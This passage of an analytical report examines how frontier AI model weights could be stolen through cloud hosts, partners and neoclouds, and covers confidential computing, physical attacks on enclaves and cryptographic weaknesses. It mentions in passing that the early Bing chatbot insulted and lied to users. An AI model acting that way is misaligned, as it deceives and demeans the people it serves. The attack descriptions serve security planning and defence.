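| Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Google Cloud |
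| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft's infrastructure |
| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure |

"Anthropic's infrastructure" need not mean buildings that Anthropic owns, since the company rents much of its computing.

Amazon has the most control on Bedrock. AWS describes the service as running entirely on infrastructure that AWS controls, and Anthropic cannot enter the account that holds its model. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a newer alternative, in which Anthropic runs the model and Amazon handles logins, permissions and billing. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* describes a service in which Google runs Claude, as Amazon does on Bedrock. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* uses a version that Anthropic manages.

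Microsoft has a smaller role. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that Anthropic operates the service whether or not the model runs on Azure, and Microsoft confirms this for the Azure version. The Azure version is hosting in the narrow sense, because Microsoft supplies the machines and Anthropic runs the model.

Anthropic cannot enter the Amazon account that holds its weights on Bedrock, so a thief who takes over an Anthropic engineer's login should not be able to use it to copy the weights from there. But this also means Anthropic has to rely on Amazon's records to know who has entered the account or whether someone has made an extra copy. Anthropic also keeps copies that its own staff can reach, and a thief with the engineer's login could go after one of those instead. Keeping Anthropic out of Bedrock therefore does more to protect the privacy of Amazon's customers than to protect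 the model from theft overall.

AWS warns customers that its standard certifications and audit reports do not cover Claude Platform on AWS, because Anthropic provides that service. Customers who need Amazon's certifications, including those for sensitive US government work, have to use Claude through Bedrock, which Anthropic does not run. The machines behind Claude Platform on AWS may still be well protected, but a lab that operates its own model cannot assume that its host's audits cover the service.

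### Who watches for misuse?

The company that runs a model can usually see how people use it. On Bedrock, customers who want Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 must let Amazon keep their prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days, according to AWS. Amazon's software checks this material for abuse, and Amazon's staff may review what it flags. Anthropic requires the review but does not receive the content. For most of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the flagged material, which software also checks.

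When Claude runs on Azure through Foundry, Anthropic's safety systems choose what to flag, and Anthropic itself can review the flagged content, though it stays on Microsoft's infrastructure. Anthropic therefore keeps more control over its safety rules on Foundry than on Bedrock.

A lab can sell a model through a cloud without giving that cloud's owner the weights, so a cloud with weak security does not necessarily endanger every model it sells. Habryka worried that Anthropic's partnership with Microsoft would put Claude's weights in less secure data centres. But of the Claude models sold through Microsoft's Foundry, only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models run on Azure. The stronger Fable and Mythos models run on Anthropic's infrastructure, and Foundry passes customers' requests to them. Anthropic has not explained this choice, which might reflect hardware or capacity rather than security.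 Foundry's documentation covers only what its customers use, so it does not rule out other copies of these models on machines that Anthropic rents from Microsoft.

### Do Amazon and Google have a licence to Claude?

The documentation for Bedrock and for Google's version of Claude shows that Amazon and Google run Claude for their customers, but this does not by itself entitle them to use the weights in their own products or research. The documentation does not mention a licence like Microsoft's. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because a user guide would be unlikely to mention one. The contracts or the companies' securities filings would be much better evidence.

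The contract terms affect whether some insider actions count as theft. Suppose an Amazon executive told a research team to study Claude's weights and use what it learned to improve Amazon's own models. This would be the kind of corporate theft that Habryka feared, unless Amazon had a licence broad enough to permit it, in which case it would be ordinary business rather than a security incident.

### GPT-4 in India

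A partner that can run a model can also release it before the lab thinks it is ready. To prevent this, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft wrote in a 2023 account of its safety practices that the board reviews models above agreed levels of capability before their first release. The companies established the board's processes in 2021 and used them for several models, including GPT-4.

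Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance, according to a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which draws on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarised the investigation.

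In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that Microsoft denied this, but Microsoft later confirmed the India test, according to Madhyamam Online. The board could still have reviewed GPT-4, as Microsoft said, after the test but before the wider release.

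Signs of a test were public at the time. In November 2022 a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to the new Bing. The complaint does not show which model wrote the replies. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not revealing at first that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it had learned there.

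OpenAI also warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into the public version of Bing, but Microsoft went ahead, according to Business Today (2023). After the launch in February 2023, the chatbot insulted and lied to users, and Microsoft had to limit its responses.

As far as anyone knows, no weights leaked in these episodes, and the harm was small. GPT-4 was also far less capable than today's models. The India test matters because neither OpenAI's advice nor a joint safety board stopped Microsoft from going ahead. OpenAI can close the account of an ordinary customer who ignores its rules, but Microsoft was running the model in its own product, so OpenAI had to rely on persuasion, the joint board and the contract.

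A lab can therefore give up some control over its model by licensing it. OpenAI loses much less control this way than it would through theft, because Microsoft has its own safety staff and OpenAI knows who has the model. But a lab that shares its weights with a partner cannot assume that its release decisions are final.

### Does a licensed partner have good reason to guard the weights?

Microsoft would lose a great deal if someone stole OpenAI's models. In October 2025 it valued its stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI at about $135 billion, so a theft that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would have cost Microsoft about $13.5 billion on paper. OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft also earns money from products built on the models. Because Microsoft can already use the models, it has little reason to steal them.

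This is a good argument that Microsoft will try to keep thieves out, but weaker evidence that it will succeed. Microsoft also had strong reasons to protect its signing key, yet Storm-0558 used that key to read government email. A partner that wants to keep the weights from others may also still use them in ways the lab dislikes. For example, perfect security would not have stopped Microsoft from releasing GPT-4 too early in India.

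Competition further divides the partners' interests. Microsoft named OpenAI as a rival in its 2024 report, alongside Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, according to B2B News (2026). A rival with a licence still has reason to protect the weights from spies, since theft would hurt its own products too, but it also has reason to use them as widely as the contract allows. More products mean copies on more servers, and perhaps more engineers who can read them. Any models Microsoft trains with OpenAI's IP may also be worth stealing, and OpenAI's security team will not be guarding them.

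A lab can avoid giving a partner some of this access by running the model itself and letting the partner build on the service. Microsoft already uses Claude this way in its Foundry Agent Service, a tool for building AI agents. Anthropic operates the model, so Microsoft doesn't need a licence to the weights. When the model runs on Azure, however, the weights are still on Microsoft's machines, and a contract that forbids Microsoft to read them doesn't physically prevent it from doing so.

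## Can a host run a model without being able to read it?

A lab can encrypt a model's weights before storing them on a host's machines, and the host cannot read them without the key. Protecting the weights while the model runs is harder, because the chip needs them unencrypted to do its calculations. Homomorphic encryption would in theory let a computer calculate with encrypted numbers directly, but it is not yet practical for large AI models. So while the model runs, the weights have to be readable somewhere on the host's machine.

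Confidential computing confines the model's weights to a sealed part of the machine called an enclave, or trusted execution environment. The hardware prevents everything else on the machine from accessing the enclave's memory, including the operating system and the hypervisor, which a host normally controls. It also disables debugging tools that could reveal what is happening inside. The chip signs a report showing outsiders which software the enclave is running, a process called attestation.

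*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), sets out a design for running AI models this way. The design assumes that an attacker may control every machine and network around the enclave, and that the lab, the host and the user do not trust one another. It therefore covers the case of an executive at the host who wants the weights.

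### From an encrypted file to an answer

Suppose a user's question goes to a rented server that has just started up and has not yet loaded the model.

1. The server fetches the encrypted weights from storage. A host that copies this file gets nothing useful without the key. At this step the lab mainly has to trust itself, because it held the weights unencrypted before it locked them, and a forgotten backup would defeat the whole scheme.
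2. The server starts the enclave. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the enclave's software and signs a report containing it, along with a new public key whose private half never leaves the enclave. The lab has to trust the chipmaker to have designed the chip well and kept its signing keys secret.
3. The lab's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software the lab approved. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key so that only this enclave can open it, and sends it over. The host carries the message but cannot read it. The lab has to trust whoever runs the key service.
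4. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory and shares them with the AI accelerator. The lab has to trust the protections on both the processor and the accelerator, and the enclave's software.
5. The user's question arrives encrypted, the model answers it inside the enclave, and the answer leaves encrypted. The lab has to trust the enclave's software to send out answers and nothing else. The user can also check the enclave before sending anything, using tools such as the one Google Cloud offers for encrypting prompts.

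The first four steps happen only when a server loads the model, so later questions go straight to the fifth.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting the weights and hiding users' conversations as separate goals, so a lab could use this method to keep the host from reading its weights and still check conversations for misuse.

### Who should hold the key?

The easiest place to keep the key is the host's own key management service, which may already be able to check attestation reports. But the host then has both the encrypted weights and the key, and could bypass the rules about who may use the key. A hacker might also get around those rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one who takes over a lab's administrator account at Amazon, edits a policy to get access to the key, and decrypts the weights without attacking the enclave.

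A lab can avoid this by running the key service on its own machine or at a different cloud company. That takes far less equipment than running a data centre, but the lab has to secure the service and write software that checks attestation reports correctly, which is difficult. The lab could also generate the key inside the enclave and never let it out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. This is even harder to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage for a key.

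A lab that ran its own key service would also have a record of every server that loads the model. Anthropic has no such record on Amazon Bedrock. If a host's executives started an extra copy of Claude on a machine prepared for theft, as Habryka feared, that copy would need the key, so Anthropic would see the request and could refuse it. For an especially dangerous model, the lab could keep the key service offline except when it had scheduled a server to load the weights.

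Attestation shows what software a machine is running, but not where the machine is. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could exploit this to redirect a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). They tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, and could also affect a lab's key service if it relied on the same protocol.

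### What else could go wrong?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish weaknesses in the components a lab relies on from mistakes it makes when putting them together. The main risks to the weights are these:

| Weak point | How the weights could get out |
|---|---|
| Enclave hardware or hypervisor | A flaw lets an attacker read protected memory or forge attestation reports |
| AI accelerator | A flaw exposes its memory, or the enclave's software fails to turn on its protections |
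| Suppliers | An attacker plants a flaw in the hardware or software before delivery |
| Cryptography | Someone breaks an algorithm that encrypts the weights or signs the reports |
| Enclave software | A bug lets an attacker run code inside the enclave |
| Key service | Its rules allow something other than the enclave to use the key |
| Retired enclaves | An attacker starts an old version with a known flaw, and the key service still accepts it |
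| Build system | An attacker adds malicious code while the lab or host is compiling the enclave's software |
| Encrypted files | A thief stores them until someone finds a way to decrypt them |

Compiling the enclave's software is delicate because the lab and the host both have secrets to protect. If Amazon compiled it alone, Anthropic could not be sure that Amazon hadn't added code that leaks the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer to solve this with a reproducible build, in which each side reads the source code, compiles it separately and checks that the results are identical.

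A larger gap is that the design covers only inference. When a lab trains a model on rented machines, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in Iowa, the weights first exist in the host's building. A host that copied them there would not need to attack an enclave later. For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either training inside an enclave too or hardening the training servers and destroying the unencrypted weights afterwards. They do not explain how to build an enclave for training.

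### Which AI chips support it?

Nvidia's H100, one of the most widely used AI chips, has offered confidential computing since 2023, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. In May 2025 Google announced machines that use the feature for training and inference. The H100 can decrypt data inside its own protected memory, so the weights can stay encrypted as they cross the server to reach it.

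The slowdown from this protection can be small. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from the Stanford group Hazy Research, reported that protection on an H100 increased the delay by just under 1% for a 32-billion-parameter model with inputs of about 8,000 tokens. The prototype was unaudited, and frontier models are much bigger. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill the memory of 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Those chips would have to exchange data constantly, and encrypting that traffic could slow them down more. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the connections between accelerators out of their design.

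Hazy Research's figure is also of little use for estimating the overhead on the hardened TPUs used in Google's Private AI Compute or on Amazon's own accelerators, which use different protections. If an accelerator such as Trainium lacks confidential computing, a host can attach it to an enclave on the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not fully secure, because the data travels between the two chips unencrypted.

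Who made the chip also matters to a lab that distrusts its host. When a lab rents Nvidia chips from Amazon, at least part of the attestation comes from Nvidia, which doesn't own the data center. With Trainium, Amazon designs the chip, owns the data center and provides the attestation, and Google does the same with its TPUs. Amazon's and Google's protections may still stop hackers and individual employees. But if either company's leaders ordered a theft, the company could alter the firmware or sign a false attestation report.

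### Do the labs use it?

It is unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI protects its strongest models this way in production. The design principles published by Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't describe how Anthropic runs Claude, and Irregular presented the work as a step towards labs being able to deploy models with such guarantees. Habryka took the paper's framing and timing as a sign that the data centres Anthropic used in 2025 did not fully meet the paper's recommendations. His inference is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because a lab could publish a design after building it.

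Companies that offer confidential AI services tend to present them as protecting users' privacy. Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, describes in its *Security Model* a service designed to keep customers' prompts and answers secret even from the operator of the machines.

The LessWrong essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that this demand for privacy could lead labs to protect their weights too, because the enclave that keeps data private can also protect the weights. It puts the chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch such services by mid-2027 at about 70%.

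### An attacker inside the building

In autumn 2025, researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three physical attacks on enclaves in server processors. All three defeated protections that rely on encrypted memory. The first two worked only on machines with an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extends WireTap's approach to recent Intel and AMD processors. An attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which a host has. The equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000.

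Chuang and colleagues extracted secret attestation keys from Intel processors in fully updated machines. Someone with such a key can sign an attestation report for a machine that has no working enclave. The researchers also passed off an attestation from an Nvidia chip in another computer as their own, and ran AI software without any protection. A lab's key service that accepted these reports would send the thief the key to the weights, even though nobody had broken the Nvidia chip itself.

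In response to *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said that physical attacks of this type remain outside the scope of its protections. It also indicated that an update could not fix the memory encryption in existing processors. AMD also considered such attacks out of scope and planned no firmware update, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Both companies expect the data centre's operator to keep attackers away from the hardware.

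This division of labour makes sense if the lab is worried about outside hackers. The host's guards keep strangers away from the servers, and the enclave keeps out anyone who breaks in over the network. But if the lab suspects the host, the chipmakers are relying on that same host for physical security. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. RAND's SL4 and SL5 also require an enclave that resists physical attack, so these processors seem to fall short by their makers' own account.

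A key service could accept only specific chips that the lab knows are in a secure place. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing checks of this kind. Such a check should stop a thief who buys a server, extracts its key at home and impersonates a machine at Amazon, but it would not stop Amazon itself, which has the approved chips in its building.

Some attacks on enclaves need no physical access. Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a software attack that defeated one of AMD's protections in 2023, and HyperTheft, which used patterns in encrypted data to recover model weights in 2024. A lab therefore still needs a host that installs updates quickly and keeps hackers off the server.

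### The December 2026 cryptography announcements

In attestation, a chip signs its report with a private key, and the lab checks the signature with the matching public key. If an attacker such as a state could calculate the private key from the public one, it could forge reports from abroad, without the physical access to a server that TEE.fail requires.

This danger became more serious in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

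Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are at risk. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the National Security Agency's advice of 2 December that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are very commonly used for signatures and key exchange, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He considered RSA, an older system, and P-384, a larger curve, possible stopgaps. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) quotes a broader warning from Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

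The effect on a particular chip depends on the algorithms that protect its attestation. If Valsorda is right, attestation reports that rely on a 256-bit curve may soon be unreliable, while those that rely on P-384 or RSA may be safe for longer. The chipmaker's certificates matter too, since a lab uses them to confirm that a signing key belongs to a genuine chip.

Chipmakers may take a long time to replace these signatures. Ivezic's *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (October 2026) summarises a finding by the research organisation MITRE that products with post-quantum key exchange were already shipping but signatures lagged behind. Intel plans to add post-quantum cryptography to TDX, its main enclave technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. That may not help a lab whose host has already installed thousands of older processors. Valsorda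 points out that authentication is secure only once a system no longer accepts any vulnerable key. A lab might therefore have to keep its most valuable models off older machines.

The key that decrypts the weights also needs protection while it is being delivered. The host carries the message containing the key, so it could record that message and keep a copy of the encrypted weights. If elliptic-curve cryptography protected the message and the host later learned to break it, the host could recover the key and read the weights. Changing the key later would not protect the copy the host already had. The lab can protect future deliveries from this attack by switching to post-quantum key exchange, which is already widely available.

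Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own migration to post-quantum cryptography forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also support a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which the five companies issued with three others.

### How much of the added access could a lab remove?

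Confidential computing could preserve most of the benefits of hosting while shutting out most of the extra people who might otherwise reach the weights. The host would still supply the chips, guards and monitoring, but the lab would control the encryption key. A support engineer at the host, or a hacker with that engineer's login, should then be unable to read the weights. Amazon already designed Nitro to lock out its own staff, but attestation would also let a lab check a machine's software before releasing the weights to it. Among the thousands of people Habryka worried about, the few who can tamper with a running server, or with the chips and software it depends on, would be the main remaining danger.

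It would offer much less protection against the host company itself. Executives can order staff to open a server, and at Amazon and Google they also control the design of some of the chips. Theft would still be harder to organise and hide, because the company would need hardware specialists as well as a cooperative administrator. A state that recruited one technician would face a similar obstacle, although it could easily afford the $1,000 of equipment.

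Microsoft's licence gives it rights to OpenAI's weights, so OpenAI could not use the technology to lock Microsoft out without Microsoft's agreement. In principle, the two companies could agree that Microsoft may run the models in its products but not read the weights.

A lab might gain even more by using enclaves to keep its own staff away from the weights. The invented lab discussed earlier has a yearly theft risk of about 14%, including 10% through its own staff and accounts and 3% through its host's staff and systems. Cutting the host's share to 1% would lower the total only to about 12.7%. Also halving the risk from the lab's own staff and accounts would lower it to about 7.8%.

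## Could a lab get this protection without depending on one partner?

A lab does not have to be Amazon's partner to use Amazon's defences. Nitro protects the servers that ordinary customers rent, and the guards, security chips and monitoring come with hosting that a lab can buy under a normal cloud contract. A lab may still depend on one partner because it needs the host's investment, has promised not to use other clouds, or cannot find enough computing elsewhere.

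### What makes a lab dependent?

Cloud companies often invest in the labs they host. Anthropic announced that Amazon had invested a further $5 billion in it as part of a deal for more computing. The investment itself did not make servers harder to hack, and it may have given Amazon little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners".

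A host can have a lot of influence over a lab, even without voting rights, if the lab cannot replace the host's chips. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also its competitors and could put their own computing needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A lab that depends on its host might hesitate to demand an inspection or complain about weak security, which could make its weights less safe.

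Exclusivity can help security, however, because fewer companies then have a reason to hold the weights. OpenAI lost this advantage when its deal with Microsoft stopped being exclusive in April 2026, although Azure's defences stayed the same. This is the best security argument for relying on one partner, but a lab could get the same benefit by using a single ordinary host, because the benefit depends only on how many companies hold copies.

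Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is an example of non-exclusive hosting. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for part of the Colossus data centres, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. SpaceX is also a rival, and was training its own Grok 5 model at one of the same sites. Anthropic can leave if it loses confidence in SpaceX's security, but if SpaceX ended the deal, Anthropic would have three months to find other computing capacity and make sure that no copy of its weights stayed behind.

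A lab can also turn to neoclouds, which are newer, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, or set up its own data centres. The main options compare like this:

| Arrangement | Effect on the risk of theft | What the lab still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| One hyperscaler, as exclusive partner | Strong defences and few companies with copies, but no easy exit if the defences prove weak | One company for nearly everything |
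| One hyperscaler, on an ordinary contract | The same standard defences | That company's prices and spare capacity |
| Several hyperscalers | Similar defences, but more copies and more staff | Each company for part of its computing |
| Neoclouds | Uneven defences, so the lab has to do more itself | Several young companies |
| The lab's own data centres | No rival running the machines, but the lab has to arrange the defences | Landlords, lenders and chipmakers |

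### Where do the models run in late 2026?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic now relies on one company. OpenAI's models run on Azure, and Amazon sells them through Bedrock. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) also lists OpenAI among the companies that rent chips from neoclouds. OpenAI is adding capacity through Stargate, its programme of very large data centres.

Anthropic has announced, or has reportedly signed, deals with a long list of suppliers:

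- Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude on their clouds. Anthropic calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner. It has also committed to buying $30 billion of Azure capacity, according to TechInformed.
- SpaceX agreed to a series of deals between May and October 2026 that give Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, Forlini reported.
- CoreWeave, one of the best-known neoclouds, has a multi-year deal to run Claude, according to The Next Web's *CoreWeave signs multi-year Anthropic deal*.
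- Nscale reportedly agreed to supply 460 megawatts over six years for $45 billion, according to Kobie (2026), in *Reports*.
- Lambda reportedly signed a six-year, $35 billion deal, according to Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia*.
- Volta signed a six-year, $10 billion deal about a week after its launch, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*.
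- Fluidstack is building data centres for Anthropic in Texas and New York under a $50 billion programme that Anthropic (2025) announced.
- TeraWulf has leased out about 401 megawatts in Kentucky for 20 years and will deliver it in 2027 and 2028, according to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Most of these computing deals will probably lead to new copies of the weights, because no chip can run Claude without them. But a contract doesn't prove that the weights are already at a site, since some of these data centres have not opened and Anthropic could use others for work that doesn't involve its best models.

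Anthropic seems to have added hosts because it was short of chips. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes a scramble for computing after demand for Anthropic's products surprised the company. The number of sites may grow further. In December, AWS and Anthropic moved to bring frontier AI to customers' own premises (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*). If the weights run on machines there, each customer becomes another host.

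### How does the risk grow with each host?

Suppose a lab's weights have a 3% chance of being stolen from each well-defended host in a given year, and a 10% chance of being stolen from a weaker site. Both figures are invented. If n hosts each have the same risk p, the chance of theft from at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Where the weights are | Calculation | Yearly chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
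| One weaker site | 10% | 10% |
| Three well-defended hosts | 1 − 0.97³ | 8.7% |
| Four well-defended hosts | 1 − 0.97⁴ | 11.5% |
| Three well-defended hosts and one weaker site | 1 − (0.97³ × 0.9) | 17.9% |

With these numbers, a lab that used four good hosts would be slightly worse off than one that kept everything at a single weaker site. Adding the weaker site to three good hosts would roughly double the risk.

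The formula assumes that the risks are independent, meaning that a theft at one host makes a theft at another neither more nor less likely. Shared credentials break that assumption. If one engineer's login can copy the weights from every cloud, a hacker needs to steal only that login, and counting the danger separately for each host exaggerates the total. Suppose two percentage points of each host's 3% risk come from the lab's shared logins and one comes from the host itself. The total for three hosts is then 1 − (0.98 × 0.99³), or 4.9%. Each extra host adds less risk than it would if the risks were independent, but changing hosts doesn't reduce the two points that come from shared logins.

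A state that has studied all of a lab's hosts will probably attack the easiest one, so a weak host may attract more attempts than a strong one. But even a state has a limited number of skilled hackers and may not be able to attack every host with full effort.

### What did SemiAnalysis find at 25 AI clouds?

Evidence can partly show how much weaker a neocloud might be. The research firm SemiAnalysis tests AI clouds and rates them in a system called ClusterMAX. Peter Hoeschele, who runs Stargate for OpenAI, says in SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ Quotes* that the system informs his team as it expands OpenAI's infrastructure.

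Between April and July 2026, the firm extensively tested 32 clusters (groups of connected servers) from 25 providers. Nanos and colleagues worked from a customer's position. They checked whether each provider had configured its systems properly and had fixed flaws that were already public, some of them for more than three years. They developed no new attacks, but they still got past the barriers between customers in several ways:

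| What failed | What the testers could reach |
|---|---|
| Control software that one provider shared among customers | Another customer's area, where they could run their own code |
| A monitoring dashboard with an all-powerful access key | Logs and usage data for every customer of that provider |
| Keys that separate customers on the internal network | A list of 532 machines and other endpoints at one provider, and 80 machines at another |
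| Containers, which are lightweight compartments for running software | Full control of the virtual machine underneath, at several providers |
| Network cards that contain their own small computers | A path to the card that enforces the firewall, on at least one machine |

The dashboard's customers included banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. Nanos and colleagues could see how heavily these customers were using their chips and the names of some of their projects. This information is much less sensitive than a model's weights, and they did not report reaching any frontier lab's weights.

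The shared control software was more dangerous, because someone who can run code in another customer's area may be able to copy what is there. The testers built a working attack in an afternoon and demonstrated it on a second account of their own. The provider had installed software more than two years out of date and had put customers on shared machines against the advice of its maker, vCluster. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) confirms that the provider ignored this advice, although vCluster has an interest in blaming the configuration.

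Nanos and colleagues did not name the providers whose isolation failed. They notified all of them, and published only after each had confirmed a fix in writing or the testers had verified one. Withholding the names was responsible, but outsiders can't tell whether any of these providers was hosting a frontier lab. CoreWeave and Azure are named only in a comparison of software versions. Azure's Nvidia driver was older than the recommended minimum in both environments tested, so hyperscalers can fall behind on updates too.

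Most of the serious findings concern only one or two providers each, so they are better evidence of how badly isolation can fail at a neocloud than of how often it fails.

### What if a lab leaves hyperscalers for neoclouds?

Large labs avoid the rental arrangements that exposed these customers. According to Nanos and colleagues, frontier labs rent whole physical machines, known as bare metal, and generally give the neocloud's operators only read-only access. They also insist on zero-trust rules, like those Google adopted for its own network. A lab that shares its servers with no other customer faces little risk from shared containers or control systems. The worst test results therefore probably overstate the danger to OpenAI and Anthropic.

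But renting bare metal leaves other weaknesses. The provider still runs the building, the network and the ports for managing servers remotely. If a previous customer tampered with the small computer inside a network card, the changes can remain after the provider wipes the server. On one cluster, a single provider key gave full control of every machine without a password. Amazon designed Nitro to remove this kind of access.

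A lab that moves from Amazon to a neocloud would have to make up for these differences itself. It could demand new network cards or reinstall the cards' software, remove the provider's keys, and use encryption the provider cannot undo. Anthropic and OpenAI can presumably afford the staff for this, but they would have to repeat the work at each neocloud because each one sets up its machines differently.

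Outsiders also have less reason to report flaws to most neoclouds. Microsoft and Google pay six-figure rewards for reports of the most serious flaws, while Together was the only neocloud Nanos and colleagues knew of that paid for reports. After an earlier test, one provider's marketing team twice asked Nanos and colleagues to remove or reword a finding because it might hurt the brand.

Attackers may also be paying more attention to these companies. In November 2026 Nanos and colleagues listed recent breaches at Lightning AI and at Fireworks, where the breach affected customers including Uber and Notion. They argued that Anthropic's measures against distillation had helped turn neoclouds and companies that run models for others into targets.

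*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* warns that the company's exposure to attack grows as it adds computing at providers whose security is not equally mature. That same month, Anthropic signed its deal with Volta, which was seven months old, according to Forkast. A company that young has had little time to build a security record, good or bad. The warning is more credible than a reassurance would be, because Anthropic had little to gain from making it shortly before listing its shares. But it is not evidence that any particular host is unsafe.

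A lab that signs with a hyperscaler may still have its model run on a neocloud's chips, because Nanos and colleagues report that Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips from neoclouds too. A lab that chooses Microsoft for its defences should therefore ask whether Microsoft will run the model in its own data centres.

### Would a lab's own data centres be safer?

Anthropic is using a programme called Anthropic Direct to try to depend less on its competitors. Other companies will provide the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, although Forlini describes the programme as Anthropic setting up its own data centres. Anthropic has committed to $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

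Running sites this way could deny access to some of the people Habryka worried about, because an executive at Google or Amazon cannot order staff to open a server in a building that neither company operates. A lab that controls the machines could also decide which chips to install, keep other customers out and require the managers to follow its access rules.

But the technicians would still work for someone else, and the lab would have to arrange many of the defences that a hyperscaler already has. An unfinished security programme at a lab's own site could protect models less well than Amazon's standard service. Whether a lab's own data centre is safer therefore depends more on who operates it, and how well, than on who leases it.

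Anthropic Direct also doesn't make Anthropic financially independent. Forlini puts potential infrastructure financing at $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. If Google helps pay for a data centre but doesn't operate it, Anthropic still has obligations to Google but gets none of its guards or monitoring. An ordinary cloud contract provides both without requiring Google to be an investor.

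### Do only close partners get special treatment?

A defender of partnerships could reply that standard cloud service is not enough. RAND placed ordinary cloud hosting at SL1, far below the level needed to stop a state attacker. A lab that wants SL4 or SL5 may need a separate building, limits on outgoing data, its own inspectors and modified hardware. A host might refuse such expensive and inconvenient measures to an ordinary customer but agree to them for a partner. Microsoft did build the Iowa supercomputer for its partner OpenAI.

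Recent deals suggest that a lab can get special facilities without such a partner. Fluidstack is designing its sites around Anthropic's work. In August 2026, Macquarie announced Theseus Infrastructure, a venture that will develop purpose-built data centres and lease them to Anthropic (Macquarie, 2026). Its owners will be investment funds that Macquarie manages and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Neither sells a rival AI model. Neoclouds also accept zero-trust terms and restrictions on their own staff to win frontier labs' business. A large, long-term order seems to be enough to get a lab its own buildings and some say over security.

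A building designed for Anthropic is not necessarily designed to keep out spies. Anthropic said the Fluidstack sites would focus on "maximizing efficiency for our workloads". No landlord commits to SL4 or SL5 in these announcements.

The argument for depending on one partner is strongest for hardware, because only Amazon can change the design of Trainium and only Google can decide how its TPUs sign attestation reports. A lab might get such changes sooner from a company whose engineers already work closely with its own. But they can work closely without the company owning shares in the lab or the lab promising to use no other cloud. Amazon would have a good reason to listen to any customer that buys enough Trainium chips, and it could sell the improved chips to others.

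Special facilities can also create dependence. A lab that has signed a 20-year lease, or adapted its software to one company's chips, cannot easily leave if the security proves inadequate. The contract should therefore give the lab the right to inspect the site and end the deal after a serious failure.

### Can a lab keep its options open without more copies?

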